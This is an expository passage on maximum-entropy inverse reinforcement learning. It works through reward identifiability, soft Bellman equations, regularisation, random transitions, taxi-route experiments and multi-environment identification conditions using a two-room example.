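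The usual remedy is to discount the entropy as well. Gleave and Toyer use the discounted causal entropy, the expected value of

−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. "Causal" means that each choice can depend only on what the agent has already seen, which will matter once transitions are random. The policy that maximises the expected discounted reward plus this entropy is the soft-optimal policy. It satisfies a softened version of the Bellman equations:

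Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

For an ordinary optimal agent, the value of a state is the largest Q(s, a). The log of the sum of exponentials is a "soft" maximum, which is close to the largest Q(s, a) when one action is much better than the others and higher when several are nearly as good. To solve these equations, the observer starts from any values and applies the first two lines repeatedly, which converges when γ is less than 1.

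In the two-room building both rooms offer the same two moves, so V(2) − V(1) = R2 − R1. The log of the odds of a over b is therefore 0.5 × (R2 − R1) in either room. The noisy expert's odds are 9 to 1, so

R2 − R1 = log 9 / 0.5 = 4.394.

We can check this with the reward (0, 4.394). The soft values are V(1) = 4.605 and V(2) = 8.999. In room 1, exp(Q) is 90 for a and 10 for b. Their sum is 100, whose logarithm is 4.605 again, and the policy takes a with probability 90/100.

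Unlike the margin methods, maximum entropy takes into account how often the expert errs. If the expert takes *a* 60% of the time, it infers a difference of 0.811. In the three-room building, where the expert took *a* 40% of the time and *b* and *c* 30% each, maximum margin planning assigned every room a reward of zero. Maximum entropy gives R1 = R3 and makes R2 higher by 0.575.

Maximizing entropy also selects a single policy in the coin-toss case, where several policies had the feature expectations (1.5, 0.5). Tossing the coin at every step has a discounted entropy of 1.39. The stationary equivalent of the single toss has 0.95, the single toss has 0.69, and taking a once and then b forever has 0. The method therefore gives both rooms the same reward and predicts that the agent tosses at every step, which is wrong if the real expert tossed only once.

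### What entropy settles

Only one path distribution has the maximum entropy among those that match the expert's counts. If two different distributions tied for the maximum, their average would also match the counts and would have higher entropy than either.

The weights are unique only if no combination of the features has the same total on every path. In the two-room building they are not unique, because the discounted steps spent in the two rooms add up to 2 on every path. Adding c to both rewards multiplies exp(θ·f(τ)) by e²ᶜ for every path, and Z by the same factor, so no probability changes. The noisy expert's behaviour is therefore equally probable under every reward of the form (c, c + 4.394). Which of these rewards the observer ends up with depends on details unrelated to entropy.

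| How the observer fixes the constant | Inferred reward (R1, R2) |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent starting from (0, 0) | (−2.197, 2.197) |
| Gradient ascent starting from (5, 5) | (2.803, 7.197) |
| Convention that R1 = 0 | (0, 4.394) |
| Only one feature, presence in room 2 | (0, 4.394) |

The first two rows differ because the expert's counts and the model's counts both add up to 2. The components of their difference therefore add up to zero, so every gradient step lowers one reward by as much as it raises the other. Starting from (0, 0), the first gradient is (1.1, 0.9) − (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.4, 0.4), and the constant never changes. Room 1 can get a negative reward, as it can with the earlier methods.

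The maximum-entropy principle doesn't in general determine a unique reward. In the two-room building, all the rewards (c, c + 4.394) produce the same policy, with the same entropy, so maximizing entropy can't select one of them. Several texts nevertheless claim uniqueness. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, write that researchers often use the principle "to obtain the unique reward function". Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that it leads to "a unique reward parameter solution". In an extended abstract, Ziebart and colleagues themselves say that the method "removes the ambiguity about reward functions", although they add in the next sentence that the exact reward may be unrecoverable from the data. The claim holds when the features are independent in the sense above,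 as in the last row of the table, but then the reward is unique because of the choice of features.

Entropy measures how non-committal the distribution over paths is. All the rewards (c, c + 4.394) share the same path distribution, so entropy can't be used to choose between them, although *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes maximum-entropy methods as preferring the "least-committal reward function" consistent with the demonstrations. The method returns one list of weights and doesn't give the probability of other lists. Gleave and Toyer contrast it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a distribution over rewards.

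The method favours distributions close to a reference distribution, although it is also commonly described as adding no bias. Snoswell and colleagues come close to this description when they write that it "makes no additional assumptions about the demonstrated behaviour" beyond matching the feature counts. In their own derivation, though, the model is the distribution that matches the counts while having the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. When all paths have the same length, the reference is an agent that chooses every action with equal probability. The method therefore measures the expert's preferences as departures from uniformly random action, and what counts as uniformly random depends on how the designer lists the actions.

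Suppose the building has two doors from each room to room 2, and the designer lists them as separate actions. An agent without preferences now goes to room 2 two thirds of the time. If an expert still goes there 90% of the time, the inferred difference falls from 4.394 to (log 4.5) / 0.5 = 3.008, even though only the list of actions has changed.

The size of the difference also depends on the weight given to entropy, which is 1 here. With a weight of 2, the noisy expert's difference would be 8.788. If the noisy expert's true reward is (0, 1), that expert is much less random than the model assumes, because an expert who maximises the soft objective for this reward would take a only 62% of the time. Doubling a reward changes a soft-optimal policy but never an ordinary optimal one. The data therefore determine the scale of the reward only relative to the entropy weight, which the designer chose.

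### Weights that run to infinity

The perfect expert has feature expectations of (1, 1), and only the policy "always a" matches them. The maximum-entropy distribution is still unique, but no finite weights produce it, because the soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. A difference of 10 between the rooms makes action a 99.3% probable, and a difference of 20 makes it 99.995% probable. The likelihood keeps improving as the difference grows, so gradient ascent never finishes.

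The same can happen with an imperfect expert and a short recording. The noisy expert has a 35% chance of taking action a ten times in a row, and a recording of those ten choices is identical to one of the perfect expert. In a route-planning problem, if the recorded drivers never make a hard left turn and other routes contain one, the weight on hard left turns goes to minus infinity.

The remedy is a penalty on large weights, such as the L1 penalty in Ng and Russell's programme. The observer then maximises L(θ) − β Σ |θₖ|. This penalty also allows for error in the expert's counts, which come from a finite sample, so the model should not have to match them exactly. Maximising entropy while letting each of the model's counts differ from the expert's by up to β gives exactly the L1-penalised problem, a result Ziebart and colleagues take from Dudík and Schapire (2006). Features with less certain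 counts can have a larger β.

In the two-room building, the policy with the highest entropy chooses a with probability 0.5 and has the counts (1.5, 0.5). With β = 0.1, the solution has the counts (1.1, 0.9), which are as close to that policy's counts as the tolerance around the perfect expert's (1, 1) allows. These are also the noisy expert's counts, so the inferred difference is again 4.394. With β = 0.01, it is 9.190. The perfect expert's behaviour determines only the sign of the difference, and β sets its size, as Rmax did in Ng and Russell's method and the unit of the loss did in maximum margin planning.

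The penalty also shrinks estimates that were already finite. For the noisy expert, β = 0.1 allows the counts (1.2, 0.8), which lowers the difference from 4.394 to 2.773. The penalty only partly determines the constant. For the perfect expert with β = 0.1, every pair of weights on the line segment from (−4.394, 0) to (0, 4.394) has the same penalty and likelihood. A penalty on the squared weights would pick the single pair that splits the difference equally between the rooms.

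As in Ng and Russell's programme, the L1 penalty also corresponds to a prior that favours small weights, so a tolerance for error and a prior belief about rewards have the same effect on the answer. The tolerance is easier to set, because the observer can estimate the sampling error from the number of demonstrations. According to Ziebart and colleagues, the bound on that error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments, they used exponentiated gradient descent, a fitting procedure that has a similar effect to an explicit penalty, instead of adding one.

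### Random transitions

When transitions are random, chance decides part of the path. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by imagining that someone draws in advance where each action will lead. Given the draw, the environment is deterministic and the exponential formula applies, with its own partition function. The exact model averages over all possible draws, which is generally too much to compute. They therefore assumed that the randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw. This gives the approximation

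P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) × the product of the transition probabilities along τ.

Osa and colleagues point out that the formula is flawed because it describes an agent that maximises its reward plus the logarithm of the transition probabilities, as if the agent could choose a lucky outcome by giving up some reward. An outcome with a 50% chance lowers this total by only log 2, or 0.69 units of reward.

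Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe route and a risky shortcut, an example they simplify from Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis. The safe route has a total reward of 1. The shortcut is equally likely to succeed, for a total reward of 3, or fail, for a total reward of −100. The safe route has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7, the successful shortcut has a weight of ½ × e³ ≈ 10.0, and the failed shortcut has a weight of almost zero. The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut 79% of the time, although the shortcut's expected reward is −48.5.

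The error appears in the backward pass, which averages the exponentials of the values of the possible next states, so one very good outcome dominates the average. The soft Bellman equations instead average the values themselves. This gives the shortcut a value of −48.5 and the safe route a value of 1, so the agent almost never takes the shortcut.

Ziebart derived these equations in 2010 by maximising causal entropy instead of the ordinary entropy of a path. Gleave and Toyer show that ordinary entropy is the sum of two parts, the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of the transitions. Maximising the sum favours some actions just because their outcomes are uncertain. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the agent's choices. The observer finds the weights as before, by alternating between solving the soft Bellman equations and moving the weights in the direction of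 the expert's counts minus the model's. In a deterministic environment without a discount, this is equivalent to the 2008 method.

Snoswell and colleagues instead defend the 2008 model. They show that it can be justified without a heuristic argument, because of all the distributions that match the expert's counts, it is the closest to the environment's dynamics. They also prove that the 2008 algorithm and a 2010 revision of it compute the wrong counts for this model, and they give a forward–backward algorithm that computes the right ones, including for demonstrations of different lengths.

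This justifies the derivation but does not solve the risk problem. The distribution closest to the dynamics can be one that no policy could produce, since it may make lucky transitions more frequent than they really are. In the proof's example, every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm predicts equal visits to all states whatever the reward, while the exact version of the model predicts more visits to the rewarded states. No agent in that environment can visit one state more often than another, so the algorithm's prediction is physically correct, although Snoswell and colleagues rightly count it as an error relative to the model.

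Snoswell and colleagues' experiments do show that the exact computation can matter. They used a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. They measured how much value an agent would lose, under the true reward, by planning with the inferred one. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm's loss was less than a tenth of that of either earlier algorithm, but more demonstrations did not reduce it to zero. Even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts, and the loss disappeared only when they removed the failed attempts from the data. This fits the objection that the model treats bad luck as preference, though they did not test that explanation. Causal entropy is the better choice for environments with substantial randomness.

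### Three routes and label bias

Probabilistic models of the expert already existed in 2008. The main alternative to the maximum-entropy model, which two groups had used in 2007, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two models using the example of a driver who has three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, the driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2.

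Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model assigns one half to each of the two equally good actions at the first junction. Routes 1 and 2 split the half for their shared road, so they get a quarter each, and route 3 gets a half. These probabilities can also change on the return trip, because the driver reaches the junctions in a different order.

Researchers who study sequence labelling call this label bias. Routes with many junctions lose probability at each one, because the action-based model compares them only with the other options at that junction and not with routes that branched off earlier. The best route may therefore not be the most probable. The soft Bellman equations avoid this by giving the shared road a value log 2 higher than that of route 3, so the driver is twice as likely to take the shared road as route 3.

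Giving equally good routes equal probabilities is a reasonable default, but it isn't always right. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which of two parallel streets they take for the last hundred metres, most drivers would think of them as one option, and the action-based model's prediction of one half for route 3 would be more accurate. As in the example of the two doors, maximum entropy counts paths, so its predictions depend on how finely the map divides them. The two models make the same predictions in the two-room building because both rooms offer the same choices.

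### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The researchers fitted this data to a road map and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 for testing.

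The map was a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible moves between them. Each trip ended at its own destination, but all trips shared the same weights. The 22 features were the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed range and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind.

Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination. Ziebart and colleagues measured how much of the predicted route's distance matched the real route, how many predictions matched over at least 90% of the distance, and the average log probability the model gave to real routes.

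| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based weights, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant but modest. Predicting the fastest route already matched 72% of the distance, and maximum entropy beat the action-based weights by about one percentage point. The gain in log probability looks larger, since it makes a typical real route almost three times as probable. But Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a limited set of reasonably good routes, to save time and exclude circular ones. If they also used this set to compute the probabilities in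 the table, their model had an advantage, because it assigned no probability to absurd routes.

The probabilities let Ziebart and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which maximum margin planning does not allow. A driver who starts out heading west is probably not going to a destination in the east, because the whole route would be very inefficient and therefore improbable. They tested this with five possible destinations and used the training trips to estimate how common each one was.

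Snoswell and colleagues later ran a similar test on taxi routes in Porto, with 19,359 trips, about 290,000 road segments and 14 features. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule that always takes the shortest path. Their version of the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule and about as badly as random weights. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results. Transitions on a road map are deterministic, so the approximation for random transitions can't be the cause. The limited set of routes in the Pittsburgh study may explain part of the difference, since the original model didn't have to handle very long and circular paths.

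Ziebart and colleagues also published the learned costs of turns and of miles on different types of road. They converted these costs to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, which sets the scale by convention. Adding a constant cost to every road segment would change the predictions because routes differ in length, so this constant is not free here, although it was in the two-room building. Other combinations of costs are free. If every mile of road belongs to exactly one road type and one speed range, we can add a second per mile to every road type and subtract a second per mile from every speed range without changing the cost of any route. We can therefore learn from the trips how much drivers prefer one whole route to another, but not how much of the cost of a slow local road is due to its speed and how much to its type.

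## Maximum entropy with an unrestricted reward

With one feature for each room, maximum entropy determined the noisy expert's reward up to a constant. This was possible only because the reward in each room didn't depend on what the agent did there. An observer who doesn't know what the expert cares about may not want to choose features, and can instead give every action in every state its own reward. The maximum-entropy model can then fit almost any policy, and infinitely many rewards fit that policy equally well.

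### A reward for every policy

Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and any function V that assigns a number to each state. Then π is the soft-optimal policy for the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states s′. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this, and also proved that no other reward on states and actions has π as its soft-optimal policy.

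The proof uses the soft Bellman equations. Moving the last term to the left gives

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] = log π(a | s) + V(s).

Exponentiating the right-hand side and summing over the actions gives exp(V(s)), because the probabilities sum to 1. V therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equations for the reward r. These equations have only one solution when γ is less than 1, so V is the soft value function. The left-hand side is then Q(s, a), and the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) = π(a | s).

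Conversely, suppose π is soft-optimal for some reward r with soft values V. Then log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). Rearranging gives the formula again.

The observer can thus assign any value to each state, and the formula gives a matching reward. The terms in V are potential shaping with the potential −V, averaged over the next state, so all the remaining ambiguity comes from potential shaping.

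Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy has only k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, since they add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

The result also makes the unrestricted model almost impossible to refute. Even an expert who chose every action at random would be soft-optimal for some reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when behaviour did not come from the assumed model, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

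### The same result in economics

Economists reached this conclusion first. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine rewards in a closely related model, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 what more an observer needs to determine them. In their field, dynamic discrete choice, random-looking behaviour has a different explanation. At each step, every action's reward includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. The agent always picks the best action, taking these shocks into account.

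Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models coincide when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. With matching units, the same reward produces the same soft values, policy and distribution of recorded data in both models. So the data can't show whether the noisy expert chooses b by mistake or for good reasons the observer can't see.

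In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that economists estimate rewards mainly to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long had a very high tax on new cars, so its past data offer little evidence of what a low tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution.

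Cao and colleagues assumed finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the identifiability results to general state and action spaces, which include continuous quantities such as a car's position and steering angle. When actions are continuous, the policy has a probability density instead of a probability for each action, and the logarithm of the density replaces log π. The density depends on the scale the observer uses to measure actions, so the choice of scale affects the inferred reward, as the list of actions did in the two-door example.

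### Why a noisy expert reveals more

For every reward in the formula, the noisy expert's value of taking b is lower than its value of taking a by log 0.9 − log 0.1 = 2.197. An exactly optimal expert's choices don't reveal the size of this gap. In that case, as Skalse and colleagues describe it, the observer can choose the value of every state and how much lower the value of each rejected action is.

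With a reward for each action in each room, the rewards consistent with the perfect expert's behavior can vary in four independent ways. Two are the values of the rooms, and the other two are the shortfalls of b, which only have to be non-negative. The rewards consistent with the noisy expert's behavior can vary in only two ways. In a larger MDP with n states and k actions, where the perfect expert takes one action in each state, there are nk free numbers for the perfect expert and n for the noisy one.

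The extra information comes from how often the expert takes the worse action, together with the assumption that the exponential formula holds with a known entropy weight.

### Two free numbers

For the noisy expert, log 0.9 is −0.105 and log 0.1 is −2.303. The formula gives

r(1, a) = −0.105 + V(1) − 0.5 × V(2)

r(1, b) = −2.303 + 0.5 × V(1)

r(2, a) = −0.105 + 0.5 × V(2)

r(2, b) = −2.303 + V(2) − 0.5 × V(1).

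If d stands for V(2) − V(1), every reward that fits consists of a constant, plus d for being in room 2, plus 2.197 − d/2 for choosing action a. The constant and d can be any numbers. The expert may like room 2, or may like action a for its own sake. Each extra unit of reward for room 2 means half a unit less for action a, because the discount factor is 0.5 and the room's reward comes one step later.

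The electrician now swaps the wiring, so that a leads to room 1 and b to room 2. The observer has stored the reward by room and action, so being in room 2 is still worth d more than being in room 1, whatever the agent does there. The soft value of room 2 is therefore still higher by d. Before the swap, this difference added d/2 to the log odds of a over b. Now it subtracts d/2, so the log odds become 2.197 − d.

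| V(1), V(2) | a in room 1 | b in room 1 | a in room 2 | b in room 2 | Chance of b after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −2.303 | 10% |
| 0, 2.197 | −1.204 | −2.303 | 0.993 | −0.105 | 50% |
| 4.605, 8.999 | 0 | 0 | 4.394 | 4.394 | 90% |

All three rewards reproduce the noisy expert exactly under the old wiring. Under the new wiring, an agent with the first reward still takes action a 90% of the time and mostly stays in room 1, while an agent with the last, state-only reward (0, 4.394) switches to action b. If (0, 4.394) is the true reward, the first agent collects 0.44 on average starting from room 1 and the last collects 3.95. Other values of d produce every other probability of taking a strictly between 0 and 1, so the expert's behaviour before the swap can't, on its own, be used to predict its behaviour afterwards.

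The first row is the log-policy reward, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which comes from setting V to 0. It is the easiest solution to compute, because the observer only has to estimate the expert's policy and take logarithms. But V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward under any transition probabilities and any discount factor. An agent that maximises this reward plus entropy will therefore repeat the expert's action probabilities in every environment, as a cloned policy would. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a class of policies, maximum-entropy IRL is the same problem as fitting a policy from that class by maximum likelihood.

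Cao and colleagues say that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted expert, whose action probabilities depend only on the immediate reward. This assumption fits the log-policy reward well but not the 2008 algorithm, whose action probabilities depend on whole paths.

### Conventions that choose one reward

The observer doesn't have to choose a reward to compare policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every reward in the formula gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. From room 1, "always a" is worth −0.211 and "always b" −4.605 under the log-policy reward. Under (0, 4.394), they are worth 4.394 and 0. The difference is 4.394 in both cases.

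The choice does matter when the environment or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself. The usual convention in economics is to fix the reward of one reference action in every state, typically that of doing nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to a condition on averages:

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s) for every state s.

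The observer chooses the weights μ, which sum to 1 in each state, and the target g. Putting all the weight on one action gives the reference-action convention. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

If the expert gives every action a positive probability, log π is bounded and the recorded states cover the states that follow them, exactly one reward fits the policy and meets the condition. The observer can find it in three steps:

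1. Estimate the policy π, which is a classification problem.
2. Solve Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)], where the sum is over the actions a′ in the next state. This is the ordinary value equation for an agent that follows μ, and regression methods can solve it.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s), with the sum over all actions a′ in s.

Suppose the observer sets the reward of b to 0 in both rooms. Step 2 then gives −4.605 for b and −0.105 − 2.303 = −2.408 for a. Step 3 gives a reward of 2.197 for a and 0 for b. The table compares this with other conventions for the same expert.

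| Convention | a in room 1 | b in room 1 | a in room 2 | b in room 2 | Chance of b after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b gives 0 in both rooms | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | 0 | 10% |
| Rewards in each room add up to 0 | 1.099 | −1.099 | 1.099 | −1.099 | 10% |
| Smallest average squared reward | −0.615 | −2.373 | 0.264 | −1.494 | 21% |
| b gives 0 in room 1 and 4.394 in room 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.394 | 4.394 | 90% |

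The first two conventions fail the swapped-wiring test if the true reward is (0, 4.394). Setting the reward of b to 0 in both rooms assumes that, apart from what happens next, taking b is equally pleasant in either room, which is false for an expert who likes being in room 2. If the true reward of b were the same unknown constant in both rooms, the convention would only shift all the rewards by that constant. The observer therefore needs to know how the reference action's reward varies from state to state, but not its overall level.

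Sometimes there is evidence about this. A firm's accounts might show what an idle machine costs at each age. Separate records might also give the outcomes in each state without the actions. If these come from the same expert, the average outcome in each state can serve as g, with the expert's policy as μ. In the two-room building, average outcomes of 0 and 4.394 would lead to the true reward. A g based on this additional data about rewards is much better justified than a zero chosen for convenience.

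In the experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, its method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that requires a single reference action. The paper's method also remained accurate as the number of actions grew. Accuracy here means closeness to the reward that meets the stated condition.

### The smallest reward

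Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose V by least squares. Among all the rewards the formula allows, they take the one with the smallest average square, weighting states and actions by how often the expert visits them in the long run. Exactly one reward minimises this average.

The noisy expert spends 90% of its time in room 2 in the long run, and takes action a 90% of the time in each room. With these weights, the reward in the third row of the table has the minimum average square, 0.35. The true reward (0, 4.394) has a much larger average square, 17.4. The least-squares reward favours room 2 a little, with d = 0.88, but an agent that uses it still takes action a 79% of the time after the swap.

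Belomestny and colleagues prove that the observer can estimate this reward efficiently. They assume that the set of actions is finite, that the entropy weight is known, that the expert's behaviour settles quickly into its long-run pattern, and that every candidate policy gives each action at least a fixed positive probability. If the candidate policies have a limited number of parameters and include the expert's, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N for N recorded steps. If the states are continuous, with d now the number of dimensions, and the soft action values have smoothness β, it shrinks like N to the power −2β/(d + 2β), up to logarithmic factors. With four dimensions and a smoothness of 2, halving the squared error takes four times as much data. They also prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate in general, even if it is given the V to use.

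These guarantees apply to the least-squares reward, so with more data the estimate for the noisy expert approaches the third row of the table, not (0, 4.394). According to the abstract, the method "resolves this ambiguity", but the more careful description in the introduction is that the criterion selects one representative of the compatible rewards. A small reward is convenient to estimate, but that is no reason to think the expert's reward is small.

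### Few changes and few features

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the reward may change between steps. This increases the ambiguity, because V can also differ at every step. Their first criterion is to prefer the reward that changes the fewest times.

Shehab and colleagues find a reward with the fewest changes over time by working backwards from the last step. Their algorithm finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, then repeats the search on the earlier steps until it reaches the beginning. It finds the start of each stretch by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible times. They prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and gives the smallest possible number of changes, although other rewards may achieve the same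 number.

When a task has a known end, even assuming that the reward never changes can greatly narrow the possible rewards. Suppose the agent in the two-room building makes a fixed number of choices and nothing matters after the last one. An expert with the reward (0, 4.394) takes action a 90% of the time until the last choice, when it takes a only 50% of the time because the next room no longer matters. An expert who likes action a for its own sake takes it 90% of the time on every choice, including the last. More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward doesn't change over time and the final payoff is known, the reward is determined up to an added constant under two conditions. There must be some time at which the agent could be in any state, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently varied discounted visits to the states. In the two-room building, two choices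 are enough to determine the reward in this way.

If no constant reward fits, Shehab and colleagues cite Occam's razor to justify preferring a reward with few changes. That preference is reasonable for a delivery driver who finishes one job and starts another, but less so for one who gradually gets tired.

Their second criterion covers some gradual changes. It minimises the number of features whose weighted sums can produce the rewards at all steps, without specifying the features in advance. For example, the state-only rewards (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) at successive steps change twice but need only one feature. If each step's reward is a column of a matrix, the minimum number of features is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank exactly is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues solve an easier convex problem instead. This criterion suits an expert with a few underlying interests that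 change only in strength.

### A second environment

An observer who can watch the expert after the electrician's visit doesn't need any of these conventions. Suppose the expert now takes b 90% of the time in both rooms. The log odds of a over b are then −2.197. By the calculation above, they also equal 2.197 − d, so d is 4.394 and the bonus for choosing a, 2.197 − d/2, is 0. Only the constant c remains free, and every reward that fits both recordings has the form (c, c + 4.394).

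The observer learned from the data that the reward depends only on the room, rather than assuming it. If the expert had continued to take action a 90% of the time, d would have been 0, and the observer would have concluded that the expert likes a itself. If the expert had taken b 60% of the time, d would have been 2.603, with a bonus of 0.896 for a, which would mean that the expert likes both room 2 and a.

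A different discount factor can serve the same purpose. Suppose the wiring stays the same and the observer also sees a second, more patient expert with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.8. The log odds of action a are the bonus for a plus the discount factor times d. If the second expert takes action a 97.1% of the time, its log odds are 3.515, compared with 2.197 for the first. The increase of 1.318 equals d times the 0.3 difference in discount factors, so d is again 4.394. If the second expert also took action a 90% of the time, d would be 0.

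### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues give a general condition. Let the two environments have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and write E₁ and E₂ for the averages over the next state. They call the environments value-distinguishing if the equation

V(s) − γ₁E₁[V(s′)] = W(s) − γ₂E₂[W(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when V or W is constant. If two soft-optimal experts share a reward and act in value-distinguishing environments, their policies determine that reward up to a constant.

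This condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) reduced it to finding the rank of a matrix in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ are the action's transition matrices in the two environments, and then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the combined matrix has 2n columns, and the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when its rank is 2n − 1. The rank can't be 2n, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour.

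The matrix for the old and new wiring has rows (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, −0.5, 1), (0.5, 0, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1, 0, 0.5). The second row minus the first equals the fourth minus the third. This is the only dependence among the rows, so the rank is 3, as required.

When only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The observer subtracts each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank n − 1. In the two-room building, both rows of the difference between a and b are (−1, 1), so the rank is 1, as required. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition determines a state-only reward from a single expert, assuming that such a reward exists. In this sense, a second discount factor provides as much information as assuming that the reward does not depend on the action.

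The earlier paper *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also used several environments, but its experts were exactly optimal, so the scale of the reward was undetermined too. In the maximum-entropy setting, the known entropy weight fixes the scale.

Rolland and colleagues checked their condition on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 every time, which is 2 × 18 − 1. They also tested two environments on a grid of 100 squares, where moves went in a random direction 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant, both in this test and when only the discount factor differed. These results confirm the algebra for soft-optimal experts but are weaker evidence about people, who may not follow the exponential formula.

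### Similar environments and different experts

Two environments can satisfy the condition but be too similar to be useful in practice. Suppose the electrician only makes the wiring unreliable, so that each action leads to the wrong room 1% of the time. The log of the odds of action a becomes 2.197 − 0.01 × d. An expert with the reward (0, 4.394) would now take action a 89.6% of the time, and one who likes a for its own sake would still take it 90% of the time. The observer would need more than 20,000 recorded choices to estimate the frequency with a standard error of half the difference between these two values.

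Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by comparing the largest singular value of the system of equations with the second smallest. They use the second smallest because the free constant makes the smallest always 0. Singular values show how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and a very small one means that small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward.

Rolland and colleagues give a related test for transition matrices that the observer has estimated. Each estimate is assumed to be within ε of the truth, measured by the largest singular value of the error. The test requires the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. For the full swap, the second-smallest singular value is 1, and the test is satisfied for any ε below 1.

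The assumption that both experts share a reward matters more, and the observer can only partly check it. If the second expert took b 90% of the time in room 1 but 60% of the time in room 2, no shared reward would fit both recordings. But if the first expert preferred action a and the second preferred action b, each by 2.197 regardless of the room, they would behave exactly like two experts who both want to be in room 2. The observer would then wrongly infer the reward (0, 4.394).

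Watching one person before and after the change is safer, if there is reason to believe their tastes have stayed the same. Rolland and colleagues suggest this for economics and finance, where the environment changes constantly.

The environment may also include another agent, whose behaviour the observer can control. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a soft-optimal follower responds. One example is a ranger who wants to anticipate poachers. If the ranger always patrols the same way, the ranger may be unable to tell whether poachers avoid an area because of the patrols or because it has few animals.

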